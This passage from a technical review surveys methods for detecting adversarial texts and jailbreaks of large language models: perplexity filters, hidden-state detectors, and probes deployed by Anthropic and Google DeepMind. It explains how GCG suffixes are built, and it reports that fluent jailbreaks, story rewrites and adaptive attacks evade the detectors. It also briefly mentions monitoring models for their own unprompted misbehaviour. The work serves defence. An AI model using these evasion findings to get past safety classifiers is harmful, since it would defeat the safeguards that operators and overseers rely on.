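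False alarms also weaken the case for discarding flagged texts in a survey of opinions, because when attacks are rare, a modest difference in false alarm rates between groups can distort the result more than the attack does. Suppose that 60% of the 99,000 genuine reviews are positive and that the classifier labels all 1,000 planted negative reviews as positive. Without a detector, the company counts 60.4% positive reviews. Now suppose that the detector flags 8% of the positive genuine reviews and 13% of the negative ones, which still averages 10%. After discarding everything flagged, the company counts 61.3%. The estimate is now about three times as far from the truth, even though the detector removed nearly all the planted reviews.

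A site can limit the harm from false alarms by using the alarm only to trigger a second step, such as the repair methods that run only on flagged texts. The second step then has to handle clean texts well, because most flagged texts are clean.

Attackers may also try to cause false alarms. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, found that altered texts could sharply reduce the accuracy of three detectors while the classifier still labeled the texts correctly. A simple check of the classifier's confidence recovered much of the lost accuracy.

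### The choice of clean texts

All these calculations treat the false positive rate as fixed for a given detector. But in Colombo and colleagues' tests on IMDB, for two of the attacks, one based on typing errors and the other on word substitutions, the rate varied by more than 30 percentage points between random selections of texts.

Chance alone should not produce so much variation in a large test. With 1,000 clean texts and a true rate of 30%, the standard error is about 1.4 points. The threshold probably contributes to the variation too. A threshold that catches exactly 90% of attacks depends on the least suspicious tenth of the adversarial texts, so a few unusual ones can shift it. If many clean texts score near the threshold, a small shift can flag many more of them. Yoo and colleagues instead fixed the false positive rate at 10% and measured the detection rate. For RDE on IMDB, the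 standard errors over three repetitions were at most 0.4 points.

An operator has to choose the detector's threshold in advance on one set of clean texts. The texts that arrive later may come from different people writing about different things, so the operator can't fix the false positive rate in advance. The only reliable way to find the rate is to keep measuring it on the site's own texts.

The clean texts in these tests are also unaltered, unlike the adversarial ones. Real users make typing errors, use translation software and choose odd synonyms. Research on a related task, telling machine-written text from human writing, suggests that this difference can matter a lot. Earlier tests of that task mostly altered only the machine-written texts. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) applied the same alterations to both kinds, using nine detectors and two collections of texts. Some alterations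 had seemed to make the detectors more accurate, but these gains vanished, and the detectors misclassified up to 100% of the altered human texts.

That result does not transfer directly, because the detectors and the task are different. But a similar control, like Feinman and colleagues' noisy images, would be easy to run for adversarial text. Researchers could make harmless changes to the clean half, keep the versions that the classifier still labels correctly, and count how many the detector flags.

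### Leaving out failed attacks

Most tests discard attacks that failed to change the label. This is reasonable if attackers can try out texts on the classifier beforehand, because they will then submit only those that work. But Yoo and colleagues think a real attacker will probably have no such access, so some submitted texts will fail.

Leaving out failed attacks makes little difference for TextFooler on IMDB, where 99% of attacks succeed, but a large difference for careful attacks. Suppose again that 1% of 100,000 texts are attempted attacks, but that the texts are news items and the attack is TF-adjusted, which succeeds about 5% of the time. Only about 50 of the 1,000 altered items would fool the classifier. At the 98.2% detection rate from Yoo and colleagues' tests, RDE would catch 49 of them and still raise 9,900 false alarms on clean items. Fewer than one alarm in 200 would involve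 a text that had fooled the classifier.

The other 950 altered items keep their correct labels. Missing them does a moderator no harm, so counting them as misses understates how well the detector works for moderation. But to a company measuring public opinion, they are planted texts like any other, and a test that leaves them out overstates the detector's performance. Because a single detection rate can't serve both users, tests should report successful and failed attacks separately.

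## Hidden-state detection for prompts to large language models, 2023–2026

Developers train chat models such as Claude and Gemini to refuse some requests, including requests for help making weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get an answer anyway. Some jailbreaks add a string of characters found by an automated search, while others place the request in a story or spread it over several messages.

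Someone attacking a large language model wants forbidden behaviour rather than a wrong label, and this changes what a detector should flag. An operator would accept the original version of an altered film review, but may want to block the plain request behind a jailbreak as well as the jailbreak itself. A jailbreak written from scratch has no original. A detector can therefore look for signs of tampering or for a harmful purpose, and a prompt can have one without the other.

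Normal inputs are also harder to define. RDE and the Mahalanobis detector compare a text with training texts that share its predicted label. A chat model assigns no label, and its ordinary prompts include computer code, homework and poems in many languages. Some harmless prompts, such as a question about how to make a bomb-shaped cake, also resemble harmful ones. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues call these prompts pseudo-malicious in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026).

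### Perplexity filters

The first jailbreak detectors did not use hidden states. GCG, a 2023 attack, adds a suffix to a harmful request and keeps changing the suffix until the model is likely to begin its answer with something like "Sure, here is how to". The suffix usually looks like gibberish, so a language model gives it a very low probability.

Alon and Kamfonas proposed refusing prompts with high perplexity, a score that earlier detectors had applied to film reviews and news items. *SafeAligner* (2024) used this filter as a baseline, computing perplexity with GPT-2, and set the threshold at the highest perplexity among plain harmful requests, so the filter lets all of those requests through. It can detect only an adversarial suffix, and the chat model still has to refuse harmful requests that lack one.

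Jain and colleagues tested two versions of the filter in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023). One computes the perplexity of the whole prompt, and the other divides the prompt into windows and flags it if any window has high perplexity. Windows help because a long prompt can hide a short suffix. Suppose 100 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 5,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is

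$$\exp\!\left(\frac{100\ln 20+20\ln 5000}{120}\right)\approx 50,$$

which is unremarkable, while a window that covers only the suffix has a perplexity of 5,000.

Jain and colleagues also changed the attack to favor low perplexity. At the strongest setting that still produced working jailbreaks, almost all attacks passed the first filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. The filters flagged about one ordinary prompt in ten, which the researchers considered heavy-handed.

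Fluent jailbreaks escape both versions because they consist of ordinary sentences. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter on emails containing hidden instructions for the model. The filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable strings but poorly against one that produced readable text. DeepMind also warns of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics, which naturally have high perplexity.

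Perplexity varies so much among ordinary inputs that an increase caused by an attack can be hard to notice. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) examined 21 texts before and after an attack called BEAST. The attack raised the average perplexity of nine texts and the maximum perplexity of only two. Perplexity differed enough between texts that any single threshold would have caused many errors.

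### Neighbours at every layer

Hidden states could reveal a fluent jailbreak if the model processes it differently from an ordinary prompt. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that hidden states and attention-layer outputs differ between jailbreaks and benign prompts in several model families.

Zhang and colleagues' detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), compares a prompt with its neighbours in every layer. It needs 800 benign prompts and 800 plainly malicious ones for reference, but no jailbreaks:

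1. Record the hidden state of the prompt's last token at each layer. This token comes after all the others, so its vector can reflect the whole prompt.
2. At each layer, rank all 1,600 reference prompts by their distance from the new one.
3. Find the ten nearest benign prompts and average their ranks.
4. Pass the resulting list, with one number per layer, to an isolation forest trained on the lists of benign prompts. This method splits the data at random until each example is alone, and unusual examples tend to need fewer splits.
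5. Flag the prompt if it is more unusual than a chosen share of benign prompts, for example 95%.

If the ten reference prompts nearest to the tested prompt are all benign, the average rank of the ten nearest benign prompts is 5.5. If 300 malicious prompts are closer than any benign one, that average is at least 305.5. In one plot, jailbreak prompts from the AutoDAN attack looked most malicious at around layers 16 to 20 and moved towards the benign prompts after about layer 22. A detector that used only the last layer could miss the earlier signs that these prompts were malicious.

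MTK resembles the method of Papernot and McDaniel, who counted the labels of an image's neighbours at every layer, but it uses the two kinds of reference prompt in place of the image classifier's labels. Like LID, its ranks do not measure how far a prompt is from the reference data, so MTK is not a density estimate. A prompt unlike anything in the collection could still have benign prompts as its nearest neighbours.

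MTK had an average AUC of 94% over ten attacks on Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. All ten attacks were new to the detector. Its AUC varied little between attacks, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Across four models, MTK had the highest AUC in 31 of 40 combinations of model and attack.

The next table compares MTK with four other detectors on Llama 2. It shows the percentages of GCG jailbreaks each detector caught and of harmless prompts, of two kinds, that it wrongly flagged.

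| Detector | Main signal | Jailbreaks caught | FPR, ordinary | FPR, pseudo-malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | Neighbours at every layer | 95 | 5 | 2 |
| HiddenDetect | Similarity to a "refusal" direction in hidden states | 83 | 5 | 6 |
| HSF | Trained classifier on last-layer hidden states | 38 | 5 | 32 |
| SmoothLLM | Change in the answer when the prompt changes slightly | 95 | 6 | 4 |
| SelfDefend | Judgement of another language model | 99 | 4 | 55 |

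MTK does well on harmless prompts with alarming words, partly because such prompts make up a quarter of its benign reference set. Zhang and colleagues therefore added them to the other detectors' training data. This usually reduced false alarms on these prompts, but the detectors often caught fewer jailbreaks.

SmoothLLM performs nearly as well as MTK without using hidden states, much as some perturbation-based detectors rivalled RDE on text classifiers. GCG's suffixes are also the kind that a perplexity filter can catch, so the average over ten attacks is better evidence for MTK than its 95% detection rate on GCG.

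All the jailbreaks in these tests began as requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful instructions, while the ordinary prompts came from other collections. MTK could therefore be detecting the harmful subject as well as the attempt to disguise it. This does not matter to an operator who wants to block both. One could separate the two by putting harmless requests into the same role-play stories, or adding the same suffixes to them, and counting how many the detector flags.

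### Mahalanobis distance for prompts

*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) applies the Mahalanobis distance method to prompts with few changes to the method. It combines features from several layers, fits one mean and one covariance matrix to legitimate prompts, and flags prompts that lie too far from the mean. The legitimate prompts include plain harmful requests, so the detector is designed to detect tampering, and the chat model has to refuse plain harmful requests itself.

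The features are strongly correlated across layers. This can produce the tiny eigenvalues that Yoo and colleagues found in BERT. Instead of dropping dimensions, as RDE does, *Revisiting JBShield* uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which mixes the usual estimate $S$ with a simple matrix that has the same variance $\bar v$ in every direction:

$$\hat\Sigma=(1-\lambda)\,S+\lambda\,\bar v\,I$$

The method computes the weight $\lambda$ from the data. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.01 and the average variance $\bar v$ is 1. A direction with a variance of $10^{-12}$ then gets a variance of about 0.01, so a deviation of 0.001 in that direction adds 0.0001 to the squared distance instead of 1,000,000.

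The paper reports that the detector works well on several types of jailbreak, but the lack of classes may be a weakness. A single Gaussian distribution has to cover every kind of legitimate prompt, and one wide enough to include both poems and computer code may also include some jailbreaks.

Unlike a text classifier, a chat model computes new hidden states for every token it writes, so a detector can keep monitoring them after the prompt has ended. *TrajGuard* (2026) tracks the Mahalanobis distance between these states and a benign reference distribution while the model is answering. A prompt that looks harmless may become easier to detect once the model has started to comply.

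### Probes trained on labelled conversations

Developers of the largest models have mostly chosen probes instead of density detectors. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's hidden states as input and learns from labelled examples. Density detectors also use hidden states, but they flag prompts that are unlike ordinary ones, whereas a probe for harmful content flags prompts that resemble known harmful ones. Such a probe should flag an unaltered request for a nerve agent and ignore a misspelled request for a recipe.

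The resemblance to the detectors for text classifiers is therefore partly superficial. A probe is a text classifier, and an attacker can reword a harmful request until the probe labels it harmless. The reworded request is an adversarial example against the probe by the definition used for film reviews.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a probe that Anthropic trained to detect requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It takes the hidden states of all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4, joined into one long vector $\psi_t$ for each token $t$, and computes a score:

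$$z_t = W^\top\psi_t+b$$

The probe averages this score over 16 consecutive tokens during training, so that one odd token cannot cause an alarm.

The labels apply to whole conversations, which creates a difficulty. A harmful conversation and a harmless one may begin with the same sentence. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% for this sentence, although it is harmless in both cases. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give more weight to the tokens with the highest averaged scores $\bar z_t$:

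$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

For three positions with scores of −4, 0 and 4, the weights are about 0.0003, 0.018 and 0.98. In a harmful conversation, the probe can give the harmless beginning a low score while adding almost nothing to the training loss. In a harmless conversation, a single high score receives nearly all the weight, so training strongly discourages false alarms.

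The probe's threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. The probe was then tested on about 7,000 exchanges by red-teamers, people hired to attack the system, none of whose work had been used in training. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, but the probe may have caught fewer than the other 98.6%, because an attack also fails if the model's answer is not detailed enough to be harmful.

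More attacks succeeded when the probe used fewer layers. The probe did almost as well as a separate classifier based on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. It also adds very little computation, because the chat model has already computed the hidden states. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

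Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, detected harmful text without labelled conversations by selecting individual neurons based on what activates them. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers.

### Short training prompts and long inputs

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on hidden states from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because defenders and attackers may ask nearly the same question. The training data included short prompts and conversations with several turns, but not very long prompts or jailbreaks.

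The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was instructed to judge the prompts itself. Kramár and colleagues chose the probes' thresholds by giving the false positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times as much weight as the share of attacks missed.

| | Linear probe | Attention probe | Rolling probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False positive rate (%)** | | | | |
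| Ordinary coding prompts | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Very long ordinary prompts | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| **Attacks caught (%)** | | | | |
| Short requests | 86.3 | 90.0 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 0.9 | 12.1 | 97.0 | 93.9 |
| Known jailbreaks | 29.5 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 91.3 |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 52.4 | 56.6 | 57.5 | 79.4 |

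The linear probe averages its score over all tokens, so a long prompt dilutes the effect of a short request, as it does with perplexity. The long ordinary prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, if 50 score 10 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.999. The attention probe learns to weight some tokens more heavily, but this helps little when there are so many other tokens.

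The rolling probe computes a weighted average for every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest. A long harmless prompt contains more runs, so it has more chances of being flagged by mistake. The rolling probe's false positive rate stayed at 1.2%, but one variant that used the highest single-token scores flagged 82% of the long ordinary prompts.

Kramár and colleagues made jailbreaks by applying known tricks, such as adding a suffix, to short requests, and tested detectors on both the plain and disguised versions. The rolling probe had never trained on jailbreaks, but it caught 97.6% of the disguised requests and 91.4% of the plain ones. The tricks may have made the requests look more suspicious. Gemini, judging the text, caught about 91% of both.

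Rewriting the requests as stories was far more effective, and the rolling probe missed 42% of them.

### A probe for long agent sessions

Chat models increasingly work as agents, which run programs and carry out many steps on their own. A single session can contain harmless work, a harmful request and a refusal, so a label for the whole session gives little information about where the harm occurred. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) divided sessions into chunks and had a language model label each one. They used more than a million labelled chunks to train a recurrent probe with about 350,000 parameters on the hidden states of Beam, a model from Reflection AI.

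The probe's threshold was set to flag at most 5% of benign validation sessions. In new sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks and flagged 5.4% of benign sessions. Kimi K3, a large language model that judged the text of each chunk, detected 72.7% of harmful chunks. The comparison favours the probe because its training labels came from the same procedure as the test labels. That procedure used several language model calls per chunk, while Kimi K3 judged each chunk in a single call.

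The false positive rate again depended heavily on the choice of harmless data. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, about a tenth of its rate on the benign test sessions, many of which deal with security.

To test detection of unfamiliar attacks, Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that Shade, an automated red-teaming agent, had made on Beam without feedback from the probe. The share of attempts that succeeded and went unflagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But for 16 of the 88 forbidden behaviours, at least one successful attack still went unflagged. This count would matter more than the average to an attacker who needs only one working prompt.

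The probe did less well on isolated requests, catching 78.7% of harmful security requests while flagging 5.7% of harmless ones. At low false positive rates, all three language models in the comparison were more accurate overall than the probe.

### Detectors in use

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both combine a probe with a slower language model. In Anthropic's system, the probe checks every exchange, and a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines only the suspicious ones. The final score for a suspicious exchange is a weighted average of the probe's score and the classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of the probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, which helps explain why the combination works better than either part.

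This system ran for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a trial that did not affect users' conversations. Out of every 100,000 queries, the probe passed about 5,500 to the second classifier, and the system would have refused about 50. Even if every refusal had been a mistake, the false positive rate would have been about 0.05%, compared with the 10% common in tests on text classifiers. Attacks are rare in real traffic, so a rate this low is probably necessary. The trial does not show what share of real attacks the system caught. In a separate test, red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability, but no method that worked on all eight target questions.

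Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes now deployed in Gemini. They also tested a combined system in which the probe decides clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the rest, about 8% of prompts. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the uncertainty was large, and it cost about one-fiftieth as much as using Gemini 2.5 Flash for every prompt. Their methods did not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to the detector, and they do not present the work as a solution to such attacks.

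Developers also want to use hidden states to monitor the model's own behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that see only the text may miss problems. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These monitors look for misbehaviour by the model even when no user has tried to provoke it, so they have less in common with adversarial-text detection than jailbreak probes do.
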